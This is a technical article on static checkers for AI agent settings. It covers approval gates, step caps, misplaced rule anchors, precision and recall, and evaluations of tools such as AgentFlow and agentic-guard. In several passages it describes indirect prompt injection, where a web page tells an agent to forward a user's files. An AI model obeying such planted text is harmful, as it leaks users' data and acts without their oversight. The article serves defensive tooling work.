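# False positives and misplaced anchors in static analysis of AI agent configurations

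## What does a static check of an AI agent's settings examine?

Static analysis means examining a program's code or settings without running the program. Software teams have long used it to find bugs and security faults, and newer tools apply it to AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other programs, usually in a loop. These tools read an agent's source code and settings files before the agent starts, and warn about settings that could let it do damage, such as a payment function that requires no approval or a loop with no limit. Many of the warnings are wrong, often because a rule checks one object or file when the developer put the setting in another.

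### A small agent and its parts

Take an agent that reads web pages and emails a summary to a colleague. In Python, with the OpenAI Agents SDK, a minimal version looks like this:

```python
@function_tool
def read_page(url: str) -> str: ...

@function_tool(needs_approval=True)
def send_email(to: str, body: str) -> str: ...

assistant = Agent(
    name="Assistant",
    instructions="Summarise the pages and mail the summary.",
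    tools=[read_page, send_email],
)

result = await Runner.run(assistant, user_request, max_turns=8)
```

The two functions at the top are tools, meaning functions or outside services that the agent may call. The SDK is an agent framework, a code library for building agents, as are LangGraph and CrewAI. The framework runs the agent in a loop, which OpenAI's *Running agents* describes. Each round begins with a call to the language model. If the model returns a final answer, the run ends. If it returns a tool call, the framework runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation and calls the model again. If the number of rounds exceeds `max_turns`, the framework raises an error.

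Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) explain their static analyser in *AGENTFLOW* with almost the same program, but split the work between two agents. One searches the web and can hand the task to the other, which sends the email. The model picks each step during the run, so reading the code cannot show whether the email will be sent. Static analysis can work out which steps the program permits, so Wang and colleagues record every transfer the code allows instead of predicting one sequence.

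An agent's tools can come from outside its own program. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to servers that offer data, prompt templates and tools. If `send_email` came from an MCP server, the agent's code might contain only the server's address and a few options. The standard warns developers to treat such tools as arbitrary code execution and to distrust tool descriptions unless they come from a trusted server.

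### Where the settings stand

An agent's configuration is all the settings that determine its model, prompt, tools, permissions and limits. In the program above, these settings are arguments in Python code. The approval is set on the tool, the tool list on the agent, and the cap on the call that starts the run. The same SDK also accepts a run configuration that replaces the agent's model settings for a single run.

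Other projects keep most settings in files. According to CrewAI's *Overview of an Agent*, new projects describe each agent in a JSONC file (JSON that allows comments), such as `agents/researcher.jsonc`, while older ones use `config/agents.yaml`. Developers can also define agents directly in Python. In the JSONC file, the step cap, `max_iter`, can appear at the top level or under `settings`, and the value under `settings` takes precedence if they differ. MCP connections usually have their own JSON files.

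The third place is environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. OpenAI's *Quickstart* puts the secret key for the model service in a variable called `OPENAI_API_KEY`, and the CrewAI project template includes a `.env` file for such values. Developers normally keep that file out of the shared repository, so a checker that reads only the repository will find the variable's name in the code but not its value.

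### The settings that checkers flag

Catalogues of rules for agents differ in detail, but they return to the same handful of risks:

- No approval before a consequential action: the agent can send an email or cancel an order before a person has looked at it.
- No cap on steps: one request can turn into a long run of paid model calls, with the side effects repeated each time round.
- Unrestricted code execution: whoever can influence the model's output can run commands on the machine.
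- Broad file access: the agent can read or overwrite private files that its task never required.
- Stored secrets: anyone who can read the repository can use the password or key written in it.

Most of these become worse when the agent also reads material from strangers. A web page can contain text aimed at the model, such as an order to forward the user's files, and the model may follow it. This attack is known as indirect prompt injection. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026), which presents a scanner for Python agents, cites earlier demonstrations of it. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* lists what a coding agent can do when it accepts its own actions automatically and has a developer's full permissions: install packages, write to any file, run shell commands and push code.

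In OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a call to a tool with `needs_approval=True` creates a pending request and pauses the run until the application approves or rejects it. OpenAI recommends this before cancellations, edits, shell commands and sensitive MCP actions. The tools page of the Model Context Protocol goes further and recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call. Rule writers have turned such advice into tests. In the example for agent-sh's *MCP-005*, the JSON definition of a tool that permanently deletes files triggers the rule until the developer adds a `requiresApproval` entry. A comparable rule in Trustabl's *OpenAI Agents SDK policy index* flags privileged tools without `needs_approval`. It has high severity but a confidence of only 0.75, so Trustabl evidently expects some of the rule's findings to be wrong.

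Each framework has its own name for the cap on an agent's steps. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists `max_iterations` in LangChain, a recursion limit in LangGraph, `max_turns` in the OpenAI Agents SDK and `max_iter` in CrewAI. The paper also shows why searching for these names is not enough. It describes a function in the open-source project bisheng that keeps calling the model for as long as the model's replies contain tool calls. The function has no step counter or timeout, and the conversation it sends back grows each round. The code contains a `break`, the usual command for leaving a loop, but it exits only a smaller inner loop. A limit can therefore be present but cover the wrong part of the code. A limit can also exist without appearing in the project's settings. Recent versions of CrewAI, for example, stop a task by default once an agent has made the same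 tool call with the same result five times.

Rules can also become outdated when frameworks change. Trustabl's *Coverage*, last reviewed in June 2026, lists a rule for CrewAI's `allow_code_execution` switch. CrewAI has since deprecated the switch and removed the tool behind it, so in an up-to-date project the rule may flag a switch that no longer does anything.

### How a rule runs

A rule is one test, and a finding is one warning that the test produces. The ESLint rule *require-max-steps* is short enough to follow from start to finish. ESLint is a linter for JavaScript, a light kind of static checker that matches patterns, and this rule concerns the Vercel AI SDK, a library in which a single call can run an agent:

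```js
await generateText({
  model: myModel,
  prompt: userRequest,
  tools: { readPage, sendEmail },
});
```

First, a parser turns the file into a syntax tree, a nested structure of calls, arguments and definitions. In the tree, the lines above are one call, with the name `generateText` and an object of three named entries as its argument. The rule then searches the tree for calls to this function and the related function `streamText`. For each match, it checks whether the object has an entry named `tools` but none named `maxSteps`. If so, the checker reports the file, the line and a message. Adding `maxSteps: 5` to the object removes the finding.

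The test does not check what the library does when `maxSteps` is absent, although that determines whether the loop is actually unbounded. It also does not check for other ways of stopping the loop. Trustabl lists `stopWhen` among the settings of the same call, but under the documented condition, a developer who used it to end the loop would still get the warning.

Trustabl's *Architecture* describes a full scanner that first walks through the project to see which languages it uses and which frameworks its dependency lists name. It then parses the code, lists the tools and agents, loads the rules for the frameworks it found, and applies each rule to every object of the right type. Imports matter because CrewAI, Google's agent kit and the OpenAI SDK all have a class called `Agent`, and only the import at the top of the file shows which one a developer is using.

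A rule can give the wrong result when a setting is not written out at the place the rule checks. If a developer stores the options in a variable and then writes `generateText(opts)`, *require-max-steps* reports nothing even when no cap exists. Its documentation lists this among the known misses, along with tools added conditionally and calls hidden inside a wrapper function. Trustabl marks an agent as "opaque" when its arguments are passed in a bundle, as in `Agent(**config)`. For such agents, a rule's author has to choose between missing some real risks and flagging some agents whose developers set the cap elsewhere.

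### Patterns and flows

Most rules of this type match patterns on the syntax tree. Searches for stored secrets are even cruder because they match the text itself. Zhang and colleagues use more than 40 text patterns to find keys and passwords. They then discard strings too regular to be real keys, such as placeholders, and assign lower confidence to matches in test or example files.

Taint analysis checks whether untrusted data from a source can reach a dangerous operation, called a sink. Suppose the email agent has a third tool that converts documents by running a shell command. A pattern rule can flag every shell command in the project. Taint analysis distinguishes a command that the developer wrote out in full from one that includes a file name chosen by the model, because an attacker could influence only the second.

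*AGENT AUDIT* traces data through code in four stages. It marks sources, such as function parameters and model output, then builds a graph of how values move between variables. Next, it looks for operations that might make a value safe, such as quoting it for the shell. Finally, it searches the graph for a path from a source to a dangerous operation, or sink, such as Python's `eval()`, which executes text as code. Each finding gets a score, which starts at 0.90 inside a tool function and 0.55 in ordinary code. A safety operation multiplies the score by 0.20. With no other adjustments, this lowers a tool function finding to 0.18, and the scanner suppresses everything under 0.30. This removes false alarms, but the list of safety operations includes Python's `isinstance()`, which only checks a value's type, so a malicious string passes as easily as a harmless one.

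The analysis by Zhang and colleagues also examines each function separately, so it loses track of values passed between functions. Older taint tools often follow values across functions, but their sources and sinks come from web applications. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) gives the typical pairing for JavaScript, a web request parameter that ends up in a database query. It proposes agent-specific flows instead, partly to reduce the false positives that come from guessing a variable's role from its name. General scanners are also adding patterns for AI code. Semgrep now offers 186 rules for AI providers and libraries, including checks for hardcoded keys and missing safety limits.

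Taint analysis and a better list of sinks don't help much with detecting a missing approval or a missing cap. To establish that either is missing, a checker needs a complete list of the places where it could have been set.

### Counting right and wrong findings

A true positive is a finding that reports a real risk. A false positive, or false alarm, is a finding where the reported risk is absent. A false negative is a real risk that the checker does not report, and a true negative is a safe setting that it rightly passes over. Three scores follow from the counts:

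- precision = true positives ÷ all findings
- recall = true positives ÷ all real risks
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two, which sits closer to the lower of them than an ordinary average would.

Suppose a checker produces 40 findings on a project that contains 30 real risks, and 24 of the findings are correct. The other 16 findings are false positives, and the 6 risks it missed are false negatives. Precision is 24/40, or 0.60, and recall is 24/30, or 0.80. F1 is 0.96/1.40, or about 0.69. A checker with a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.60 would have the same F1 but would miss 12 of the 30 risks instead of 6.

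Precision also depends on the project. Suppose the same checker scans a second, more carefully configured project, with only 5 real risks but as many harmless settings that trigger the rules as the first project had. It finds 4 of the 5 risks and again raises 16 false alarms. Recall is still 0.80, but precision drops to 4/20, or 0.20. Teams that configure their agents well can therefore expect a larger share of their warnings to be wrong.

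Precision is easier to measure than recall because someone can judge each finding the tool reports. Recall requires a list of all the real risks, including those no tool has reported, and nobody has such a list for a large collection of projects. Researchers can plant risks themselves or have experts annotate a small set of programs, but the recall score then depends on what they chose to include.

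The two kinds of error affect different people. A false positive wastes the time of the developer who has to check the file and find that nothing is wrong. It can also hold up the rest of the team, since Zhang and colleagues supply a setting that makes an automated build fail when the scanner reports a severe finding. If the developer adds a second approval prompt to satisfy the scanner, users have to click once more for every email. A missed risk has no immediate effect on the developer, but it can later harm whoever pays for the model calls when a loop runs all night, or the user whose files were emailed out because a web page contained instructions to send them. Most of these people will never have seen the checker's output. F1 gives a missed risk the same weight as a false positive, even when the false positive only wastes ten minutes of a developer's time.

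## Which object should a rule inspect?

Every rule has an anchor: the object, call or file that it inspects and to which it ties its verdict. For *require-max-steps*, the anchor is the call to `generateText`, because a developer sets `maxSteps` on that same call. Other settings are less tidy, and a rule's author can confuse three things:

- the object that bears the risk, such as the tool that sends an email
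- the object on which the developer makes the setting, which can be the tool, the agent, a server connection or the call that starts the run
- the line where the checker reports the finding

An anchor is misplaced if it is on an object that doesn't carry or control the setting. "Misplaced anchor" is not an established term, and toolmakers tend to record such cases as false positives or known gaps.

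Sometimes the risk and the setting belong to the same object, which gives the checker an obvious line to report. With `@function_tool(needs_approval=True)`, that object is the tool. But although the agent does the looping, in the OpenAI Agents SDK the developer sets the step cap in the call to `Runner.run`, which may be in another file.

The choice of line also affects a checker's scores. Suppose five agents share one email tool, and a checker overlooks the tool's approval setting. It raises one false alarm if it reports at the tool and five if it reports at each agent. With four correct findings elsewhere in the project, its precision is 4/5 (0.80) in the first case and 4/9 (0.44) in the second, although it made the same mistake. Trustabl had a similar problem with overlapping rules. It removed MCP tools from its rules for Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK so that projects using both would not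 get two findings for one fault.

### Two wrong anchors for one approval

The two-agent email program that Wang and colleagues use to introduce their analyser, AgentFlow, has its approval setting in a place that a simple rule would not check. Shortened and slightly adapted, it looks like this:

```python
send_email = HostedMCPTool(tool_config={
    "type": "mcp",
    "server_label": "send_email",
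    "server_url": "...",
    "require_approval": "always",
})

ops_agent = Agent(name="OpsAgent", tools=[send_email])

research_agent = Agent(
    name="ResearchAgent",
    tools=[web_search],
    handoffs=[handoff(agent=ops_agent)],
)

await Runner.run(research_agent, user_request, session=session)
```

The approval setting is an entry in the configuration of `send_email`, and neither agent's definition mentions it. Now take a rule that expects approval on the agent's constructor, the call that creates the agent:

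```python
# Rule A
for call in calls_to("Agent"):
    if "needs_approval" not in call.arguments:
        report(call)
```

Rule A reports both agents, and both findings are false alarms. `OpsAgent` cannot send anything until someone approves, and `ResearchAgent` can reach the email tool only through `OpsAgent`. The developer cannot satisfy the rule, because the SDK does not accept an approval setting in the constructor. Rule A therefore flags every agent in every project. It finds all the real risks, but its precision is just the share of agents that lack a necessary approval. If 30 agents in 100 lack one, precision is 0.30, the same as for a checker that warns about every agent without reading the code.

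An author who notices these false alarms might widen the anchor to the whole file:

```python
# Rule B
if calls_to("Agent") and "approval" not in file_text:
    report(file)
```

Rule B correctly passes the original program. But suppose the developer then gives `OpsAgent` a second tool:

```python
@function_tool
def delete_file(path: str) -> str: ...

ops_agent = Agent(name="OpsAgent", tools=[send_email, delete_file])
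```

The agent can delete a file without asking, but Rule B reports nothing because the word "approval" still appears in the email tool's configuration. Rule A still reports `OpsAgent`, at the same place and with the same message as before. A researcher who judged the findings agent by agent would now count this finding as correct, even though Rule A did not inspect `delete_file`. Precision figures can include such accidental hits.

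Trustabl sometimes uses a file-wide anchor. In TypeScript programs built on the Claude Agent SDK, developers often pass an agent's options in a variable. When Trustabl cannot read the options there, it searches the file for any list named `allowedTools` and treats its contents as the agent's tools. This can pick up too much if the file contains several unrelated lists, which is a documented limitation. Trustabl could then flag one agent for a permission to run shell commands that only another agent has.

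A better rule starts from each agent, follows the names in its tool list and checks every tool separately:

```python
# Rule C
for agent in calls_to("Agent"):
    for name in agent.arguments["tools"]:
        tool = definition_of(name)
        if is_risky(tool) and not needs_approval(tool):
            report(tool)
```

The loop is short because the difficult work happens in the three functions it calls. They must find the right definition, determine whether the tool is dangerous, and recognize every way a developer can require approval for that type of tool.

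### Where frameworks put the same safeguards

The OpenAI Agents SDK alone has several ways to require approval. OpenAI's *휴먼인더루프 (HITL)*, the Korean edition of its guide to human approval, lists `needs_approval` for function tools, agents that other agents call as tools, and the built-in tools that run shell commands or edit files. Connections to local MCP servers take `require_approval` instead. For a hosted MCP tool, which OpenAI's service calls on the agent's behalf, `require_approval` goes inside `tool_config`, as in the email example.

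When one agent calls another as a tool, the developer can require approval before the inner agent starts, before it uses one of its own tools, or both. A rule that checks only the inner tool might raise an alarm even though a person already approves the outer call. The alarm would still be partly justified, because that person approves before the inner agent has chosen what to do.

Microsoft's Agent Framework also sets approval on the tool. The Japanese edition of Microsoft's tutorial, *人間が介入する承認を伴う関数ツールの使用*, explains that the developer adds `approval_mode="always_require"` to the decorator, the line above a function that turns it into a tool. According to Microsoft's *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals*, the run then ends with a request for the missing input instead of a final answer, and the program that called the agent must get the input and start a new run with it.

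LangGraph developers can put the gate on the agent. *How I Built a Static Analyzer for Prompt Injection* (Krishnegowda, 2026) recommends passing `interrupt_before=["send_email"]` to the function that builds the agent. Rule A would be closer to correct here if it checked for that argument name. LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, has developers set the step cap by passing a `recursion_limit` to the call that starts the graph.

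| Framework | Safeguard or permission | Where the developer sets it | If the developer leaves it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Approval, function tool | Tool: `needs_approval` | Tool runs without approval |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Approval, hosted MCP tool | Tool: `require_approval` in `tool_config` | OpenAI's API asks for approval |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Step cap | Run call: `max_turns` | Built-in cap applies |
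| OpenAI Agents SDK | Code execution | Agent's tool list, for example `ShellTool` | Agent has no such tool |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Output checks | Agent, run configuration or individual tool | No check |
| LangGraph | Approval | Agent: `interrupt_before` | No pause |
| LangGraph | Step cap | Run call: `recursion_limit` | Built-in cap applies |
| LangGraph | Code execution | Agent's tool list, for example `PythonREPLTool` | Agent has no such tool |
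| CrewAI | Step cap | Agent: `max_iter` | Built-in cap applies |
| CrewAI | Code execution | Agent: `allow_code_execution`, now deprecated | No code execution through this switch |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Approval | Tool: `approval_mode` | Tool runs without approval |

Changing the name isn't enough to adapt a rule from one row to another. A rule that looks for a step cap on the agent is anchored correctly for CrewAI but will fire on every agent in the OpenAI SDK, where the cap is set on the run call. AutoGen adds another place for a limit, the group chat object, where `max_round` caps the number of rounds among several agents. That object is only a piece of configuration, but Trustabl catalogues it with the agents so that its rule on missing round limits can inspect it.

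Output checks are awkward to inspect because where they are attached also determines when they run. OpenAI's documentation says that an agent's output checks in the OpenAI SDK run only if that agent produces the final answer, while its input checks run only if it is the first agent in the chain. It also says that a developer can set both kinds in the run configuration rather than on an agent. In the email program, either agent may produce the final answer, depending on whether the model hands the task over. A rule that accepts an output check on `ResearchAgent` as sufficient would therefore overlook every run that ends with `OpsAgent`.

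Trustabl has a TypeScript rule that flags certain agents without input checks when they use hosted tools that bring in outside content. If such an agent only receives tasks from other agents, the developer can silence the warning by adding an input check that will never run. OpenAI advises putting validation next to the tool that causes the side effect, which is also the easiest place for a checker to find it.

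### When leaving an argument out is safe

An agent's behavior depends on the effective value of a setting, which is the value the developer wrote or, if there is none, the framework's default. A rule that checks only whether the argument is present treats every default as dangerous.

The step cap is a clear case. OpenAI's *Runner* reference page lists a named constant as the default for `max_turns`, and the documentation site Tessl gives its value as 10 for version 0.6.0. `Runner.run(agent, request)` therefore has a cap, so a warning about an unbounded loop would be wrong. LangGraph also has a finite default. LangChain's *GraphRecursionError* explains that the framework prevents infinite loops by raising an error when a graph uses up its steps.

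A different rule, with a different message, could still reasonably check whether 10 turns is too many for a particular agent. OpenAI counts one call to the model, including any resulting tool calls, as one turn, so the cap does not directly limit how many emails an agent sends. A checker would need to know what the tools do before applying this rule.

If a developer leaves out `needs_approval` on a function tool, the tool runs without asking for approval, so a rule should flag the missing setting. For remote MCP servers, OpenAI documents the opposite default in its Responses API, the service that the SDK calls. The API asks for approval before it shares any data with the server, and a developer has to set `require_approval` to `"never"` to turn this off. A rule for these servers should flag `"never"` and ignore a missing setting. If it used the same test as the rule for function tools, it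 would flag the safe default and miss `"never"`, because `require_approval` is present whether it is set to `"always"` or `"never"`.

Even this default may depend on the layer of software. OpenAI's *Integrations and observability* shows the same hosted MCP tool in two languages. The Python version sets `require_approval` to `"never"`, while the TypeScript version omits the field. If the two examples are meant to behave alike, the TypeScript library must be filling in `"never"`, and a missing field would then let the tool run without approval. A rule's author can't confirm this from the API guide and would have to check the default in each library, and recheck it with each new version.

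### Approval settings that stop nothing

A rule can also inspect the correct object but infer too much from it. An MCP server often offers many tools, and a single approval setting can treat them differently. In an example for its JavaScript SDK, OpenAI requires approval for a tool that fetches content from any web address but exempts two others that search code and fetch documentation. If a developer added the web-fetching tool to the exempt list by mistake, a rule that checked only for `requireApproval` would still pass the program.

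The setting may also behave in unexpected ways. *Response API*, a bug report on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a configuration with an empty list of exempt tools. The developer expected every call to need approval, but the API issued no approval requests. Reading the developer's code would not have revealed this behaviour. This is one person's report, and OpenAI may have fixed the behaviour since.

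Whether a call needs approval can depend on its content. In OpenAI's guide, the `needs_approval` argument of an email tool is a function that returns true only if the subject line contains the word "refund". A rule that accepts any value for this argument will pass the tool, even though most emails are sent without review. If the rule accepts only `True`, it will flag the tool, even though the developer may have deliberately limited review to refunds. The checker could read the function, but it can't determine whether the condition suits the business.

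Some tools accept a callback, a function that the framework calls to approve or reject a request without pausing for a person. When the run does pause, the application's code decides what happens next. The JavaScript example in OpenAI's guide to human review sets `needsApproval: true` on a tool that cancels orders, but its loop then prints the name of each pending tool and approves it without asking anyone. This keeps the example short, but a developer who copied it would have a tool that passes every approval rule described so far and an agent that cancels orders unsupervised. Here the application's loop controls approval, and its code may be far from the definitions of both the agent and the tool.

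### Following names to their definitions

Rule C depends on which object a name refers to. In `tools=[send_email]`, the name could refer to a function in the same file, an object from another file or a variable that the program has reassigned. Finding the right object is called alias resolution. General program analysis can do this, but it won't by itself connect the agent to the tool, because the program contains no ordinary call from one to the other. Instead, the developer puts the object in a list, and the framework later lets the model call the tools in that list.

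Wang and colleagues built AgentFlow on an existing analysis engine called YASA and added a catalogue of what each framework's constructs mean. The catalogue covers 143 constructs in five frameworks, from 48 in the OpenAI SDK to 15 in CrewAI. AgentFlow first looks for these constructs in the code, then traces each name back to its definition, and finally writes the result as a list of facts. For the email program, the important ones are:

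```text
Transfer(ResearchAgent, OpsAgent)
Call(OpsAgent, SendEmail)
BranchIf(ApprovalPolicy, SendEmail)
```

`Transfer` means that one agent may hand the task to another, `Call` that an agent may use a tool, and `BranchIf` that a policy stands in front of the tool. AgentFlow joins the facts into a graph with six kinds of node: agents, prompts, models, capabilities (mostly tools), memory and control policies. Separate sets of edges record which parts belong together, where control can pass and where data can travel. The control path for the email runs:

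ResearchAgent → OpsAgent → ApprovalPolicy → SendEmail

Each possible transfer of control is a triple (a, g, t), where a is an agent, g is the policy in between (⊥ if there is none), and t is the agent or tool that receives control. A rule for missing approvals could look for every triple (a, ⊥, t) in which t is a dangerous tool. In the extended program, it would find (OpsAgent, ⊥, delete_file) and not flag the email tool. It would also work for a framework that puts the gate on the agent, provided the catalogue translated that gate into the same kind of triple.

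AgentFlow's published query for risky tools is less selective. It looks for tools that an agent can reach under the influence of a prompt, and it counts paths that pass through a policy. So the query, as defined, would report the email tool even if a person has to approve each message. The graph contains the information needed to check for missing approval, but someone would still have to write that rule.

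Step caps would take more work. The formal definition attaches a policy to an agent or a capability, and the policies the paper describes are approvals, guardrails, permission checks and validation constraints. The definition has no separate node for the call that starts a run, which is where both OpenAI and LangGraph put the cap. Wang and colleagues suggest that future checkers could use cycles in the graph to find unbounded loops. A cycle would show that the agents can keep passing a task back and forth, but the checker would also have to attach the cap from the run call to avoid repeating Rule A's mistake.

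A less complete resolver can fail to identify the target of a handoff. Trustabl links two agents when a handoff names an agent in the same file, but it records the target as external if the developer wraps the name in the SDK's `handoff(...)` helper, as in the email program. It would detect that `ResearchAgent` can hand off the task, but not that the receiving agent has an email tool.

### What three tools recovered from 60 projects

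Wang and colleagues compared AgentFlow with Agent-Wiz and Agentic Radar, two open-source tools that work mainly from the syntax tree. They drew 20 projects each from the OpenAI SDK, LangChain/LangGraph and CrewAI, sampling by size so that neither small demonstrations nor large repositories would dominate.

| | Agent-Wiz | Agentic Radar | AgentFlow |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Projects analysed, out of 60 | 60 | 31 | 59 |
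| Agents | 284 | 149 | 738 |
| Tools and other capabilities | 35 | 54 | 314 |
| Prompts | none | 32 | 599 |
| Control policies | none | none | 60 |
| Structural links | 97 | 73 | 973 |
| Control links | 185 | 352 | 639 |
| Data links | none | none | 1,222 |
| Median links per project | 0 | 2 | 28 |

The row on control policies matters most for approval rules. The two syntax-tree tools recovered no control policies, so a rule built on their output could not tell an approved email tool from an unapproved one. Agentic Radar failed on 29 of the 60 projects, which partly explains its low totals. In the projects it could analyse, it found about 11 control links each, slightly more than AgentFlow, but it trailed AgentFlow in the other rows.

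These counts show what each tool produced, but there is no list of what the projects actually contain to check them against. Two of the researchers inspected AgentFlow's graphs for errors, but the comparison does not give the share of recovered items that were correct. AgentFlow also includes every connection the code might permit, so a high count is partly a result of its design. The tool listed 599 prompts in these 60 projects but only 434 in a second test on 100 projects that included them, so the two tests evidently counted prompts differently. I think the comparison is good evidence that AgentFlow records kinds of information that the other tools leave out, but weak evidence about how much of the projects' actual contents it captures.

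The extra analysis takes a median of 14 seconds per project across the full collection of 5,399, and about 164 seconds at the 95th percentile. That seems acceptable for an automated check before a release, but too slow for a warning that appears as a developer types. AgentFlow covers only Python and is less effective where developers have built their own agent structure without a recognised framework. Its catalogue needs updating whenever a framework changes.

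### Component lists without links

The 100-project test concerned a different type of tool, which produces a bill of materials, an inventory of the parts in a piece of software. Companies use these inventories to find which products contain a component that has turned out to be unsafe. For agents, an inventory might include models, prompts, tools and MCP servers.

The three existing inventory tools listed many components but few relationships between them. Trusera's tool listed 3,615 entries, mostly models, software packages and similar items, but no relationships. Drako's listed 971 components and 107 relationships, none of which connected an agent to a tool, prompt, model, memory or another agent. Cisco's listed 141 components and 22 relationships, 20 of which connected an agent to its model. AgentFlow analysed 98 of the projects and listed 2,295 components and 1,008 relationships, including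 403 between agents and their tools.

A rule that inspects an inventory without links has the same problem as Rule B. The inventory may show that a project contains an email tool and a file-deletion tool, but not which agent can use them. AgentFlow's formal definition of its inventory pairs each agent with prompts, models, capabilities, memory and other agents, but not with control policies, so anyone checking approvals has to go back to the graph.

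### Prompts in named constants

Alias resolution matters for rules about a single argument too. agentic-guard, Krishnegowda's scanner for LangGraph and the OpenAI SDK, has a rule called IG002 that flags system prompts assembled while the program runs. The system prompt contains the agent's standing instructions, and if a developer inserts a user's text into it, the user may be able to override them. The rule's anchor is the `instructions` argument, which is the correct object. The false alarms came from how the rule read it:

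```python
ANALYST_PROMPT = "You are a careful financial analyst."

agent = Agent(name="Analyst", instructions=ANALYST_PROMPT)
```

The prompt is fixed text, but the argument contains a name instead of a quoted string. An early version of the rule took the name as a sign that the prompt could change. *The Missing bandit for AI Agents*, an earlier post under the name San Krish, reports this problem in a scan of nine well-known open-source codebases with more than 3,000 Python files and notebook cells. The scanner now looks up constants in the same file.

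The scan produced a second group of false alarms, on agents whose `instructions` argument is a function. The OpenAI SDK officially supports this, so agentic-guard now treats all such functions as safe. I think this exemption is too broad. A developer who inserts user text directly in the argument can move that code into a function, and the warning will disappear even though the risk remains.

After these fixes and the removal of test files and known-safe patterns, Krish counted 22 real prompt-injection patterns, all in examples and tutorials. The later article is more cautious and leaves precision and recall for a future version. It attributes most of the remaining false alarms to two functions, `dedent(...)`, which only removes indentation from a block of text, and `load_prompt(...)`. Calls to `load_prompt(...)` are harder to judge, and the article also cites one in OpenAI's Cookbook as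 a textbook case of the risk. The warning is justified if users can upload the file that the function loads, but if only the developers can change that file, the prompt is as safe as a constant.

agentic-guard's other rule, IG001, has a more basic anchor problem. It flags an agent that has both a tool for reading untrusted material and a tool for taking a consequential action, with no human approval between them. Since the model chooses the calls, the rule assumes that anything the first tool reads could influence the second. This is a reasonable way to handle a flow that never appears in the code, but the rule looks for both tools on the same agent. In the email program, one agent reads the web and the other sends the email. If the developer removed the approval setting, a malicious web page could still influence the message through the handoff or the shared session, but neither agent would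 meet the rule's condition.

Krishnegowda recommends splitting a risky agent in two, provided the halves don't share the model's context. To check that condition, a rule needs the links between agents that AgentFlow records. The recommended alternative for the OpenAI SDK is `StopAtTools`, an argument on the agent. If IG001 accepts only that argument, it will also flag agents whose developers followed OpenAI's advice and put `needs_approval=True` on the tool.

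The rule identifies dangerous tools by searching for known words in their names and descriptions. It matches a function called `send_email` but misses one called `process` that also sends email. Krishnegowda defends this approach by arguing that developers have a reason to write clear names and descriptions, because the model also relies on them to choose a tool. That is true of most code written in good faith, but the rule is still anchored to the name when the risk lies in the function's body. A planned rule will check function bodies for calls that send email, run commands or contact other servers.

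Imports still cause false positives for the prompt rule. agentic-guard does not follow names from one file to another, so if the developer moves `ANALYST_PROMPT` to `prompts.py` and imports it, the warning comes back even though the agent receives the same fixed text.

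## How often is a setting that looks missing defined in another file?

CrewAI's older project layout splits each agent between two files. In the example from CrewAI's *Agents*, shortened and lightly edited here, a YAML file describes two agents in words:

```yaml
# config/agents.yaml
researcher:
  role: Senior Data Researcher
  goal: Uncover cutting-edge developments
  backstory: A seasoned researcher

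analyst:
  role: Reporting Analyst
  goal: Create detailed reports
  backstory: A meticulous analyst
```

A Python file then creates the agents and gives them their tools:

```python
# crew.py
@agent
def researcher(self) -> Agent:
    return Agent(tools=[SerperDevTool()],
                 config=self.agents_config["researcher"])

@agent
def analyst(self) -> Agent:
    return Agent(config=self.agents_config["analyst"])
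```

A checker that reads only the YAML will find no tools, model or step cap for either agent, which makes six apparent gaps. `crew.py` fills one by giving the researcher a search tool. The CrewAI framework fills four more. It takes the model from an environment variable or uses a default, and it makes an agent give its best answer after 20 iterations unless the developer chooses another number. The last gap is real but harmless, since the analyst only writes reports and needs no tools.

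### 835 configuration files

Liu (2026), in *λ_A*, measured how often a configuration checker reports a setting as missing when another file defines it. Liu collected 2,225 YAML and JSON files from GitHub through 43 code searches and a scan of 17 large repositories, then converted six formats into one and kept 835 valid agent configurations, of which 441 (53%) were for CrewAI. Files from the same repository tend to share a layout, so these configurations provide less evidence than 835 from unrelated projects would.

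The λ_A of the title is a lambda calculus, a small formal language for describing functions. Liu's checker, `lambdagent lint`, translates each configuration into this calculus. A model call becomes a function from text to text, a list of tools becomes a choice between branches, and the agent's loop becomes a function that calls itself a limited number of times. The checker has 26 rules, most of which report parts missing from the translated program.

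| Missing or faulty field | Configurations with this error | Share of 835 |
|---|---:|---:|
| `terminate` tool | 483 | 57.8% |
| System prompt | 282 | 33.8% |
| Model | 51 | 6.1% |
| Step cap | 1 | 0.1% |
| At least one error | 786 | 94.1% |

Liu calls the 786 configurations "structurally incomplete", meaning that each file alone does not describe a whole agent. Liu adds that such an agent may still run without problems. CrewAI projects keep their tools in Python by design, so they account for most of the `terminate` findings. But the rate was still 87.6% in the 394 configurations for other frameworks.

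### What the repositories contained

To find out how many errors were real, Liu drew 50 of them from the non-CrewAI configurations and read the repositories they came from, including the Python code, README and environment files. In 27 cases the field was missing everywhere. In the other 23, Python code or an environment variable supplied it. That gives a precision of 54%, with a 95% interval from 40% to 67%. The same formula gives very wide intervals for the separate fields:

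| Field | Correct findings | Precision | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model | 6 of 8 | 75% | 41–93% |
| Step cap | 10 of 14 | 71% | 45–88% |
| System prompt | 11 of 28 | 39% | 24–58% |

Prompts did worst because many frameworks have developers write them in Python. A prompt can run to several paragraphs, and developers often assemble it from a template, a user's name or the current date, which is easier in code than in YAML. A model name is a short string that a team may want to change without editing the code, so it suits a settings file better.

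In the hand check, 23 of the sampled errors (46%) were wrong findings. Liu concludes from these that 46% of production configurations split their meaning between YAML and Python. The sample doesn't support that wording, because it could not include configurations that triggered no error.

The sample also doesn't match the full results well. It contains 14 step-cap errors, although the checker reported only one in all 835 configurations. It has no `terminate` findings, although at least 42 of the 483 in the full results must come from outside CrewAI. Perhaps the sample included warnings, or Liu drew it with a different version of the rules. Applying the sample's rates for prompts and models to the 272 prompt errors and 46 model errors outside CrewAI gives a precision of about 44% instead of 54%.

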